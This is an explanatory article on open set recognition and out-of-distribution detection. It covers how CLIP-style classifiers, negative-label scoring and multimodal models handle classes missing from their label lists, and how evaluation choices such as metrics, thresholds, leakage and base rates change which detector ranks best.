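CLIP has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that turns phrases into vectors in the same space. Pretraining raises the similarity between matching images and captions and lowers it between mismatched ones. To build a classifier, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a T-shirt", and can add a class later just by writing another prompt. The model predicts the class whose prompt vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector, meaning the smallest angle between them.

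The prediction always comes from the list, so the classifier is closed-set again. In CLIP, matching image-text pairs typically have similarities of about 0.3 and mismatched ones about 0.1, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*. Suppose a photo of an owl has similarities of 0.13 with "T-shirt", 0.10 with "coat" and 0.09 with "shoe". Dividing these by 0.01, a typical temperature, gives logits of 13, 10 and 9, and softmax then gives "T-shirt" 94%. If the user adds "owl", with a similarity of 0.30, softmax gives it more than 99.99% with the same encoders, so the earlier error came from the list.

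### Testing images with and without their class name

Miller and colleagues ran the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through six vision-language classifiers twice, first with all 1,000 class names as possible answers and then without the name of the class in the picture. They counted every answer in the second run as an error. They then measured how well a score, such as the maximum softmax probability, separated these errors from the correct answers in the first run.

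With the full list, accuracy ranged from 62.1% for CLIP to 78.5% for LanguageBind, a newer model. When the threshold was set to keep 95% of the correct answers, precision was only 46% to 58% even with the best score for each model, so about half of the accepted answers were wrong. The published counts imply that CLIP accepted about 69% of the images whose names were missing from the list, and LanguageBind about 53%. When the threshold was raised until 95% of accepted answers were correct, the best model lost almost 90% of its correct answers, and the others lost more.

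Rejecting images with low similarity to every prompt, the approach suggested by the owl example, worked worse than using softmax. CLIP's AUROC was 0.722 with the largest cosine similarity and 0.797 with the maximum softmax probability. More accurate classifiers also separated errors better, in line with the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found. The correlation disappeared among seven object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them.

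This is a hard test, because removing one breed of dog from the list leaves many similar breeds. It can also count correct answers as errors. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images of 625 ImageNet classes in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. Their counts imply that for about 44% of those images, removing the original label would leave at least one correct name on the list, usually because the picture shows several objects. The 625 classes exclude most wild animals, so this share may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

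### What negative prompts change

One remedy is to add prompts that stand for "something else" and reject any image whose best match is one of them. Miller and colleagues tried random strings of letters, such as "braxl", and random vectors resembling those of the real prompts. The table shows the effect of 2,500 random strings.

| Model | Accuracy | Images given a listed name when the right one was missing | Precision when keeping 95% of correct answers |
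|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% → 57.3% | 50,000 → 35,092 | 46.2% → 49.8% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% → 68.4% | 50,000 → 22,872 | 52.8% → 66.1% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% → 69.1% | 50,000 → 21,230 | 54.7% → 68.2% |

The strings caught more than half of the errors for two models, but they also removed correct answers. The precision figures do not reflect that loss because they include only the correct answers that remained. For some models, the strings mostly caught low-confidence errors, which a threshold would have rejected anyway. The effects of random vectors were less predictable. With 2,500 of them, accuracy barely changed for LanguageBind but fell from 75.7% to 21.1% for SigLIP.

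Listing every noun in the language is unlikely to solve the problem of unknown classes. When Miller and colleagues extended the list of class names with real ones related to those in ImageNet, both accuracy and the detection of classes missing from the list got worse, because each added name is another label the model can wrongly choose.

### Scoring against known and negative labels

Jiang and colleagues' method, NegLabel, instead predicts the class from the known labels alone and uses negative labels only to decide whether to reject the image.

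1. Collect tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database, and compute a text vector for each.
2. Measure each word's distance from every known label and take the 5th percentile of these distances. With 1,000 known classes, this is roughly the distance to the 50th closest label.
3. Keep the 10,000 words with the largest values as negative labels, and divide them into 100 groups.
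4. For a new image, compute this score in each group:

 S = Σ_known exp(cos/0.01) / (Σ_known exp(cos/0.01) + Σ_negative exp(cos/0.01)),

 where cos is the similarity between the image and a label.
5. Average the 100 scores, and reject the image if the average is below a threshold.

Grouping the negative labels limits the effect of accidental matches. Suppose a photograph of a T-shirt has a similarity of 0.30 with "T-shirt" but 0.32 with one negative label, and all the other similarities are about 0.10. With all 10,000 negative labels in one sum, the score is 0.12. With the labels split into 100 groups, only one of the 100 scores is that low, and the average is 0.99.

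Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of many labels by counting matches. If a known image matches each negative label with probability 0.01 and an unknown one with probability 0.02, then 100 labels give about 1 match for the known image and 2 for the unknown one, a difference that chance can easily reverse. With 10,000 independent labels, the expected counts are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of 10 and 14. Real labels overlap in meaning, and the words added as the list grows lie closer to the known classes. Average AUROC rose from 0.916 with 1,000 labels to 0.942 with 10,000, then fell to 0.927 with 50,000.

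These tests used ImageNet as the known data and four other collections as the unknown data. At a threshold that kept 95% of known images, NegLabel accepted an average of 25.4% of unknown images as known, compared with 43.9% for the maximum softmax probability over the known labels. NegLabel's rate was 1.9% for iNaturalist plant photographs but 43.6% for textures.

These results look much better than Miller and colleagues' because the unknown classes were easier. NegLabel chooses words far from the known labels, so it is unlikely to choose the name of a new dog breed when the known classes include over a hundred breeds. When Jiang and colleagues took both known and unknown classes from ImageNet, NegLabel accepted 40.2% of the unknown images in the hardest case.

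Later methods try to choose better negative labels. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) asks a multimodal model for things that look like a known class but belong to a different group, such as "gray wolf" for a husky. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that rules of thumb for choosing negative labels fail to capture how words relate in meaning, and corrects for the resulting bias.

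### Answering "none of these"

Multimodal language models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini, answer questions about images in free text, so they can reject every name they are offered. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 22,831 multiple-choice questions about objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Every question included the option "None of the above", which was the correct answer to 14.6% of them.

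| Model | Correct when a listed answer was right | Chose "none" when it was right | Chose "none" when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 81.6% | 51.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79.8% | 52.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 38.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 83.0% | 34.6% | 1.6% |
| Cambrian-8B | 53.9% | 65.3% | 28.6% |

Qwen3-VL-235B was the best of the 27 models at picking a correct listed answer, but it chose "none" in only about a third of the cases where "none" was correct. Cambrian, a much weaker model, correctly chose "none" more often, largely because it chose "none" more often in general. Similarly, when the 20 open-source models were instructed to be cautious, they chose "none" more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and they got no better at telling the two cases apart.

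Five people answered a sample of the questions and correctly chose "none" 67.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the best model on the same questions. That comparison rests on only 40 human answers. A second set of questions, all with "none" as the correct answer, gives less clear evidence that people do better. People chose "none" for 62.0% of them. On a closely matched version, the best open-source model chose it for 60.8% and the average open-source model for 24.3%.

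These questions test whether a model notices that the right answer is missing from the list, not whether it can detect a class absent from pretraining, since most of the objects are ordinary. The difficulty also occurs with video. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that six video models were about as confident in their chosen answer after the researchers removed the correct option as before.

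Rejection looks more successful in other work. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) found that models allowed to reject corrupted images were almost perfectly accurate on the images they did classify. But a model can achieve this by rejecting most images, and corrupting an image does not change its class. *Dr. No* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which gives credit only if the model answers a solvable question and abstains on a paired version with no solution.

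Models also have trouble rejecting photographs that lack the information needed to classify them. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) collected bird photographs from which experts could not determine the species, for instance because identifying it requires hearing its song. Sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, separated these from photographs of identifiable birds with areas under the curve of 0.39 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. This task is ambiguity rejection, since the models may know the species.

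A model that answers in free text can also name something that isn't on the list. When Kisel and colleagues gave models all 1,000 ImageNet names, some answers fell outside the list despite the instructions. Earlier studies had counted such answers as wrong. Replacing each with the closest listed name raised accuracy from 75.4% to 76.4% for GPT-4o and from 43.4% to 52.7% for LLaVA-OneVision. This is reasonable when every image belongs to a listed class, but in open set recognition it would replace correct names for unknown classes with wrong ones, such as changing "owl" to a garment when the list contains only garments.

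### Requests that match no known intent

The same task arises in text chatbots. A banking assistant that recognises requests to check a balance or block a card should reject a question about the weather. Researchers call such requests out of scope, and the standard benchmark is CLINC150, according to *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026). Other researchers use news articles or questions sorted by topic and hold out some topics as unknown classes.

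One approach is to tell a language model in its prompt that it can reject an input. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) prompts Mixtral 8×7B, LLaMA-3 70B and a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1 with a list of intents and a definition of an out-of-scope label. The models need no training examples, but they have to infer what each intent covers from its name alone.

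*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) uses a small classifier first and sends only uncertain requests to a language model, which chooses among the classifier's top few intents or answers "out of scope". To train the language model without any unknown requests, the method pairs each known request with a list of wrong intents and labels the pair out of scope. For example, the model learns to reject "Block my card" when the options are "check balance" and "transfer money". This is the text equivalent of Miller and colleagues' test with the correct name removed. Every training request still comes from a known intent, so the model may fail to reject a new intent close to a listed one, as with the wrong-label training in C2AE.

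*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) argues against treating "out of scope" as one more class, because rejection becomes less accurate as the number of intents grows. Its method first uses a one-class model to decide whether a request is in scope, then chooses the intent.

### Whether pretraining removes the problem or hides it

The argument that broad pretraining removes most of the problem is based on how much these models recognise without task-specific training. NegLabel, which uses no ImageNet training images, had a higher average AUROC than eight older detectors applied to a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Prompt the Unseen* (2025) withheld some labels while training a model to connect images with language, and the model still identified objects in a separate collection 2.7 times as often as expected by chance.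 However, its language component had already been pretrained on text, so the withheld words were hardly new to it.

The opposing view is that a good score may only show that the "unknown" classes were in the pretraining data. Researchers can sometimes check for this overlap. Lawrence and colleagues excluded BioCLIP-2 because its training set overlapped with 57% of their identifiable bird photographs, but they could not check GPT-5 or Gemini, whose training data are not public. Even when the data are searchable, a caption search can miss an owl in the background of a picture if the caption doesn't mention it.

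Pretraining can also make background data less useful. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) fine-tuned CLIP with 15 million web images as known unknowns, and detection got worse. The paper suggests this probably happened because CLIP had been pretrained on those same images, so the fine-tuning damaged features that were already good.

Studies disagree about how much prior exposure to the test classes inflates results. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) trained one network on all of ImageNet and another on ImageNet without the classes that would later count as unseen. Their results differed only marginally on a small collection of office objects. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also considers overlap unlikely to change its findings much. In contrast, Li and colleagues found higher AUROC for models whose pretraining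 data included the test classes, but those models were also pretrained on more data overall, so the comparison does not isolate exposure. Removing the classes is the better experiment, but doing so at the scale of ImageNet provides little evidence about training on hundreds of millions of captioned images.

In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure recognition directly instead of trying to determine what a model saw in training. They paired about 30,000 images with 553 concepts, including recent, fictional and culturally specific ones. They counted a concept as recognised if its similarity to the image exceeded a threshold set for each model using unrelated images. The 37 models recognised between 1.3% and 79.8% of the pairs. On a harder subset, the average was 48.4% for models released in 2022, 41.1% for 2023 and 52.4% for 2025, so newer models were not reliably better.

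Some of these failures have other causes. The threshold was strict because it had to exceed the best match among all 553 concepts for 95% of the unrelated images. Luo and colleagues also selected the harder subset for its low similarity scores under one version of CLIP, and some pairs test unusual viewpoints or misleading text in the image. The wide range still suggests that web-scale pretraining does not cover everything. Broader coverage also would not be enough for a classifier that must choose from a fixed list, since Miller and colleagues' classifiers failed on ordinary ImageNet classes that they could usually name when the names were on the list.

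## How detectors are tested and how the test decides which one wins

Whoever designs a test chooses which classes to hold out as unknown, what data developers may use for tuning, where to set the threshold and which metric to report. Each of these choices can change which detector ranks first.

### Which classes to hold out

Neal and colleagues assembled the standard small-image benchmarks in 2018. Three of them, which use handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, each have six known classes and four unknown ones. The others are CIFAR+10, CIFAR+50 and TinyImageNet. According to Vaze and colleagues, researchers usually repeat each test with five different selections of known classes and report the average AUROC.

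Five selections are a small sample of the 210 ways to choose six classes out of ten. Neal and colleagues' AUROC on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.038 across the five selections, so its average has a standard error of about 0.017. If two papers draw their selections separately and their results vary this much, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.024, so a gain of 0.02 over another paper's figure may come from easier selections. Testing both detectors on the same selections removes much of this noise. Vaze and colleagues reused the selections from the published tests of ARPL.

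The small benchmarks also lack a clear definition of a class. CIFAR-10 has one class for all dogs, so a dog of an unfamiliar breed counts as a known input there, but in ImageNet that breed may be an unknown class. Vaze and colleagues proposed the Semantic Shift Benchmark partly for this reason. It uses collections of birds, cars and aircraft with well-defined categories, such as species. It also includes the ImageNet test, whose close and distant unknown classes come from a cleaned version of the full ImageNet collection. The cleaned version has about 11,000 categories.

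Wang, Vaze and Han compared open set recognition with out-of-distribution detection in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024). *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) cites that comparison for the conclusions that simple scores remain competitive, though their performance can change markedly at larger scale, and that a test is most meaningful when an explicit taxonomy separates known classes from unknown ones.

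Bakhtiarvand and colleagues applied the second conclusion to epileptic seizures, using EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Their known classes were the four seizure types recorded in at least 12 patients, and their unknown classes were four rarer types. This resembles clinical practice, where the rare types lack training data.

They also removed each known type from training in turn, keeping the same four rare types as the unknown classes. AUROC on the rare types reached 0.78 when generalized non-specific seizures were missing from training, but was only 0.48 to 0.55 when tonic-clonic seizures were missing. How hard an unknown class is to detect therefore depends on which classes the network was trained on.

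### Accuracy and the F-measure

Scheirer and colleagues describe a classifier that accepts 1 of 100 positive test images and rejects all 100,000 negative ones. Its accuracy is 99.9%, although it misses 99 of the 100 images it should find. Averaging accuracy over classes, a common remedy for unbalanced data, is not possible because the total number of classes in an open set problem is undefined.

The F-measure exposes this failure. The classifier's precision is 1, because the one image it accepts is positive, but its recall is 0.01. The harmonic mean of the two is

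2 × 1 × 0.01 / (1 + 0.01) = 0.02.

The F-measure equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of positive inputs accepted, FP is the number of negative inputs accepted, and FN is the number of positive inputs rejected. The formula does not count correct rejections, so a detector cannot raise its F-measure by rejecting a large number of easy negatives.

However, the F-measure depends on the ratio of known to unknown inputs. Suppose a detector accepts 80% of known inputs and 10% of unknown ones. With 100 inputs of each kind, its F-measure is 160/190, or 0.84. With 100 known and 1,000 unknown inputs, it falls to 160/280, or 0.57. A system that accepts everything would get 0.67 in the first test and 0.17 in the second. F-measures from tests with different ratios are not comparable, and even within one test, a figure such as 0.67 means little without the score for accepting everything.

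### Measures at a fixed error rate

AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of known and unknown inputs, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Researchers therefore often report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, or FPR@95. This is the share of unknown inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested on house numbers had an FPR@95 of 78.3%.

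Some researchers treat unknown inputs as the positive class, which reverses the meaning of this measure. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, use a threshold meant to reject 95% of unknown images and report the share of known images that it wrongly rejects, which was 31% on one of their datasets. That figure and the 78.3% are both called FPR@95, but they measure different errors.

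Neither version checks whether an accepted known input has the right label. The OSCR curve does. For each threshold, it plots two quantities:

- the correct classification rate, which is the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly
- the false positive rate, which is the share of unknown inputs that it accepts

The area under the curve is the probability that a random known input is classified correctly and scores higher than a random unknown one. It cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy or its AUROC.

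Two detectors can have the same accuracy and the same AUROC but different OSCR areas. Suppose both give five known inputs scores of 0.99, 0.96, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four unknown inputs scores of 0.97, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40. Both have an AUROC of 13/20, or 0.65. Each detector mislabels one known input, but not the same one.

| Score of known input | Unknown inputs with lower scores | Detector A's label | Detector B's label |
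|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | right | wrong |
| 0.96 | 3 | right | right |
| 0.90 | 3 | right | right |
| 0.80 | 2 | right | right |
| 0.60 | 1 | wrong | right |

Only correctly labelled inputs count towards the OSCR area, so it is 12/20 = 0.60 for detector A and 9/20 = 0.45 for detector B. Detector A is better because its mislabelled input has a low score and would be rejected at most useful thresholds. With a threshold of 0.88, both detectors accept one of the four unknown inputs, but A classifies 60% of the known inputs correctly and B only 40%.

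Face recognition researchers use almost the same curve under different names. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* defines the false alarm rate as the share of strangers' photographs whose best match in the gallery reaches the threshold. The detection and identification rate is the share of enrolled people's photographs whose best match is the right person and reaches the threshold. Researchers usually report this rate at a fixed false alarm rate, such as 1%.

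The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the error rate for verification, which compares a photograph with only one enrolled person. If a stranger has a 0.1% chance of matching each person in the gallery, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1.2% in a gallery of 12 people and 45% in a gallery of 602. A matcher that works well for verification can therefore raise far too many false alarms when it searches a large gallery.

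The seizure study shows how the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues tested seven scores on seizure types held out of training, using patients new to the network. The energy score had the highest AUROC (0.583) and the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest (0.544). But at thresholds that accepted 5% of the held-out recordings, the Mahalanobis distance had the highest correct classification rate, 10.0%, compared with 7.7% for the energy score. These gaps are similar in size to the variation between the three repetitions, so neither ranking is reliable.

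### Rare unknowns and false alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if unknown inputs are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unknown inputs and wrongly flags 5% of known ones. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are unknown, it flags 95 of the 100 unknown inputs and 495 of the 9,900 known ones. Of its 590 alarms, 84% are false.

| Share of inputs that are unknown | Unknown inputs flagged per 10,000 | Known inputs flagged per 10,000 | Share of alarms that are false |
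|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 98% |

AUROC and FPR@95 are the same in every row, so this problem doesn't show up in either metric. It can also go unnoticed on benchmarks, where inputs from unknown classes are usually common. In the CIFAR-10 test, about 40% of the images come from unknown classes, and only 7% of this detector's alarms would be false. If 1% of inputs were unknown, the detector would have to flag less than 1% of known inputs for at least half of its alarms to be correct.

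When a system checks faces against a watch-list, few of the people it sees are on the list, and an alarm means that it has accepted someone as a match. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* gives the example of airport cameras that compare faces with a list of known criminals. Suppose one passenger in 10,000 is on the list, and the system has a detection and identification rate of 90% at a false alarm rate of 1%. Among a million passengers, it would correctly identify 90 of the 100 people on the list and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

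Airport staff pass the cameras regularly, so a staff member who resembles someone on the list could set off an alarm every day. A test with one photograph of each stranger would not reveal this problem. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* suggests using staff as known unknowns in training, since the airport can photograph them in advance.

### Leakage between tuning and testing

A test is fair only if the developers have not used its unknown classes to build or tune the detector. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection may use extra data as examples of unfamiliar inputs during training, but the strictest form of open set recognition allows no such data, even for choosing between models. Vaze and colleagues compared only methods that met this stricter condition, so they excluded one strong method that used real unknown images to select its model.

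*Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* shows how results depend on which unknowns a developer has seen. Its test divides the people in the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset by how many photographs each person has.

| Group | Photographs per person | People |
|---|---|---|
| Known | more than 3 | 602 |
| Known unknowns | 2 or 3 | 1,070 |
| Unknown | 1 | 4,096 |

The three methods compared had similar accuracy, up to 96%, when every test photograph showed an enrolled person, but they differed when the test included strangers. Cosine similarity with a threshold did not work well. Linear discriminant analysis, which learns a projection that separates the people in the training set, rejected the known unknowns very well but not people it had never seen. The Extreme Value Machine handled both groups with similar precision. A test containing only known unknowns would therefore have made linear discriminant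 analysis look much more useful than it was.

However, the researchers chose the Extreme Value Machine's two settings by comparing results on test photographs that included the unknown people. This probably gave it some advantage over cosine similarity, which has no such settings to tune. The advantage may be small, since the results changed only slightly across much of the range the researchers tried. This was also a laboratory test with photographs of public figures, so it provides no direct evidence about airport cameras.

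A study of cattle shows how badly leakage can distort a result. BC, Chaudhary and Nepal (2026), in *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification*, identified cattle from the pattern of ridges and beads on the muzzle, which resembles a fingerprint. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, an early version of their test gave a detection and identification rate of 23.8 ± 20.9%. They blame three defects in the test:

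1. They trained one model and then divided the animals again, so some "unknown" animals had been in its training set.
2. They chose which saved version of the model to use by its performance on the same images they used for the final result.
3. At such a low false alarm rate, only one or two scores from unknown animals set the threshold, so a single animal filed under two names could control it.

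The third defect, duplicate identities, probably explains much of the instability. The corrected test has about 1,400 images of unknown animals, so a 0.1% false alarm rate permits only one or two false alarms. If an animal is enrolled under one name and counted as unknown under another, the images under the second name match the gallery almost perfectly. The database contained 19 duplicate identities with about 15 images each. One of them would push the threshold so high that the system rejected most enrolled animals, but only in divisions that separated the two names. The duplicates therefore made results look worse, although leakage often makes them look too good. Choosing a model on the test images should also make results look too good. BC and colleagues do not report a separate figure for each defect.

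For the corrected test, they removed the duplicates and split the remaining 249 animals into 124 known, 50 unknown for tuning and 75 unknown for the final test. They repeated this five times, training a new model each time. The detection and identification rate at 0.1% was 93.6% for their own model and 96.1% for MegaDescriptor-L, a larger model pretrained to recognise individual animals.

Even in the corrected test, which score was best depended on the measure. With MegaDescriptor-L, a score that combined similarity with two other signals had the largest OSCR area, 0.9955 compared with 0.9953 for plain cosine similarity. But at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, plain similarity identified 96.1% of the enrolled animals and the combined score 93.7%. OpenMax did worse than either. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it identified 90.3% of the animals, compared with 98.1% for plain similarity.

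These rates apply to enrolled animals that were also in the training set, but a farm would regularly enrol new ones. When BC and colleagues added animals from outside the training set to the gallery, with eight photographs each, their own model ranked the right animal first 97.1% of the time. The right animal both ranked first and passed the threshold in only 89.4% of cases, compared with 96.5% for animals from the training set at about the same false alarm rate. With one photograph each, the rate fell from 89.4% to 75.6%. All the images came from one herd and one camera, so other farms may get different results.

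### Setting the threshold in advance

Most of the cattle results use an oracle threshold, which the researchers calculated from the scores of the unknown inputs in the test set. A working system can't do this because it needs a threshold before any unknown inputs arrive.

One way to set the threshold is to use only known inputs, as Hassen does. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues set it at the 5th percentile of the scores of known recordings, aiming to reject 5% of them. They took these recordings from patients who were in neither the training set nor the test set. A network tends to give higher scores to data it has already seen, so a threshold based on training patients would be too high and would reject too many new recordings from known classes.

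Detectors can still accept many unknown inputs. In the seizure study, when the threshold preserved 95% of the network's correct classifications, the seven scores accepted between 76% and 87% of the recordings of rare seizure types.

Another option is cross-class validation, in which some known classes are treated as unknown. Pilarek, Musialek and Górska (2026), in *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning*, do this with images of veins in fingers, wrists and hands. They try a range of thresholds and describe choosing the one that maximises OSCR or AUROC, or one that meets a limit on false positives. A limit on false positives determines a threshold, but AUROC cannot guide the choice because its value does not depend on the threshold.

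BC and colleagues tested whether such a threshold carries over. They set it for a 1% false alarm rate on the 50 unknown animals reserved for tuning, then applied it to the 75 test unknowns.

| Model | Oracle detection rate at 1% false alarms | Detection rate with the transferred threshold | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own model | 96.4% | 96.5% | 1.03% |
| MegaDescriptor-L | 98.1% | 98.2% | 2.44% |

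MegaDescriptor-L had the better oracle results, but it produced more than twice as many false alarms as intended, possibly because images of the same animal tend to get similar scores. A few test animals that resembled enrolled ones could therefore have caused most of the extra alarms. BC and colleagues also found that the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold rose as they enrolled more animals, as expected, because each added animal is another chance for a false match. They recommend recalibrating on each farm.

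It is possible to summarise a system by the share of all inputs that it handles correctly at a threshold fixed before the test. One name for this is operational open-set accuracy. If a share a of the inputs are known, it equals

a × (correct classification rate) + (1 − a) × (1 − false alarm rate).

With the transferred thresholds in the cattle study, the winner by this measure depends on what share of the images show enrolled animals. If half do, MegaDescriptor-L handles 97.9% of the images correctly and the other model 97.7%. If only a tenth do, the figures are 97.6% and 98.7%. MegaDescriptor-L is ahead whenever the share is above about 45%. The measure includes errors that come from the threshold, which AUROC leaves out, but it requires an estimate of how common unknown inputs will be. It also counts every error equally, although missing a sick animal's record and confusing two healthy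 animals may have very different consequences.

### New patients and new seizure types

A test can also give a high score to a detector that responds to the wrong kind of novelty. Suppose that in a seizure test, the recordings of known classes came from patients in the training set, while the recordings of unknown seizure types came from new patients. A detector could then get a high AUROC by telling familiar patients from new ones, even if it had learned nothing about seizures.

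Bakhtiarvand and colleagues guarded against this by taking all the known test recordings from new patients. Many patients had more than one seizure type, so the researchers could also measure the effect by comparing recordings of a held-out type from new patients with those from patients whose other seizures were in the training set. For generalized non-specific seizures, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.60 on new patients and 0.51 on patients seen in training. For focal non-specific seizures, it was 0.53 for both groups.

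They conclude that part of the 0.60 may reflect new patients. But the known recordings in that comparison also came from new patients, so patient novelty alone would have given an AUROC of about 0.5. Patient novelty more likely lowered the 0.51, because in that comparison the recordings to be rejected came from familiar patients and those to be accepted came from new ones. The lower figure suggests that the score depends on the patient as well as the seizure.

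A related problem remains for the rare seizure types, on which the best score, the Mahalanobis distance, reached an average AUROC of 0.66. Only 17 patients had these seizures. If a few of them had unusual recordings for another reason, such as age or medication, the detector could reject those recordings without recognising a new type of seizure. Settling this would take more patients, not just more recordings from the same 17.

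An average also hides differences between patients. With a threshold that rejected 10% of known recordings, the detectors rejected almost none of the held-out recordings from most patients and many from a few. A hospital could therefore see a reasonable overall detection rate even though the system missed almost all recordings from most patients with a new type.

### When the result is a count

Ecologists who photograph plankton usually want to know how common each group is, and the label of any one image matters less. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how much a detector distorts the estimated make-up of a community. If p_i is the true share of group i and q_i the estimated share, with one extra group for everything unknown, the distortion is

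½ Σ |q_i − p_i|.

Suppose a sample is 50% copepods, 30% water fleas and 20% unknown organisms, and the system reports 40%, 20% and 40%. The distortion is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. It is 0 when the estimate is perfect and 1 when the estimate and the sample have no classes in common.

Errors in such a count can add up or cancel out. On one dataset, the classifier mistook most images of bivalves, an unknown class, for gastropods, so many bivalves in a sample would look like a sudden increase in gastropods. But if the system wrongly rejected five gastropods and accepted five bivalves as gastropods, the distortion would be zero even though ten images were misclassified. Low distortion therefore doesn't show that the individual labels are right.

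Chen and colleagues ran tests on three image collections, one of animal plankton and one of algae, both from the Baltic Sea, and one of mixed plankton from a Swiss lake. They scored each image by an ordinary classifier's maximum softmax probability and used validation images to set the threshold in several ways. The table shows the average distortion on simulated communities of 500 test images.

| Threshold | Baltic animals | Baltic algae | Swiss lake |
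|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95% of known images | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Maximises the F-measure for detecting unknowns | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Rejects 95% of unknown images | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Minimises distortion in validation communities | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The thresholds that caught the most unknown images distorted the estimated communities most, because they also rejected many known organisms. For the Baltic animals, the threshold with the best F-measure accepted 43% of known images, whereas the one chosen to minimise distortion accepted 92%. In the Swiss lake, never rejecting anything gave a distortion of 0.20, and rejecting 95% of unknown images caused much more distortion.

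The figure of 0.70 for the Baltic animals also shows a problem with transferring the threshold from validation to test images. A distortion this large requires the system to have rejected well over half of the known organisms. Yet Chen and colleagues report that rejecting 95% of unknown images on this dataset means rejecting only 31% of the known ones. The 31% probably comes from the test images, while the threshold in the table comes from validation images of different unknown classes. If those classes were harder to tell apart from the known ones, the threshold would have been far too strict for the test.

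The best detector also changed with the measure. The maximum softmax probability had the highest AUROC on all three collections, including 0.893 for the Swiss lake. But for that lake, a score based on the distance to each class's mean feature vector reduced the distortion to 0.09, compared with 0.12 for softmax. The rankings of all the tested scores by AUROC and by distortion agreed closely for the Baltic animals (rank correlation 0.90) but only weakly for the other two collections (0.29 and 0.38).

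Choosing a threshold to minimise distortion requires validation communities that resemble those the system will be used on. Chen and colleagues built theirs by resampling labelled images, which let them control the share of unknown organisms. In a real lake, that share can change with the season. The best threshold also depends on what the ecologists want to report. For the Baltic animals, the threshold that gave the most accurate diversity indices on validation data raised the distortion from 0.12 to 0.21, and the one that best identified the three most common groups raised it to 0.27.

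## Whether the older methods were forgotten

The 2013 definition and OpenMax both appeared before most of the deep learning methods described here. In 2020 Mundt and colleagues argued that deep learning researchers frequently overlook what this earlier work had established. They list five "forgotten lessons". Two concern the order in which a system learns its tasks and the growth of its architecture. The other three concern unknown inputs:

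- Researchers train models in a closed world, but people use them in an open one, where ordinary neural networks make overconfident predictions on any input.
- Uncertainty does not reveal which inputs are unknown.
- Neither calibrating a network's confidence nor training it on chosen negative examples can cover the limitless range of unknown inputs.

Mundt and colleagues mainly criticise two neighbouring fields, continual learning and active learning. In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks and has to retain the earlier ones. In active learning, a system chooses which examples people should label next. Researchers in both fields usually test their systems only on classes that appear in training. Mundt and colleagues concede that "forgotten" is an exaggeration for machine learning as a whole, but they say the lessons have had too little effect on how deep learning researchers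 evaluate their systems. They support this with examples, not a count of papers.

Mundt and colleagues trace the lesson about overconfidence to a 1990 study of handwritten character recognition by Matan and others, which found that thresholding the network's outputs was generally not enough to reject unknown inputs.

They explain why chosen negatives fall short with the example of a network that learns to tell cars from airplanes. Blue sky may be enough to identify an airplane, so the network confidently labels a ship on a blue sea "airplane". Adding ships to the training data as known unknowns could correct this mistake, but the network may also rely on noise patterns or background details that no one would think to cover.

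### Uncertain is not unknown

The lesson about uncertainty draws on *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), in which Boult and colleagues argued that uncertain inputs are not the same as unknown ones. The classifier is uncertain about the shoe halfway between a sneaker and an ankle boot, even though both are known classes, and it confidently labels the owl "t-shirt", even though it saw no owls in training.

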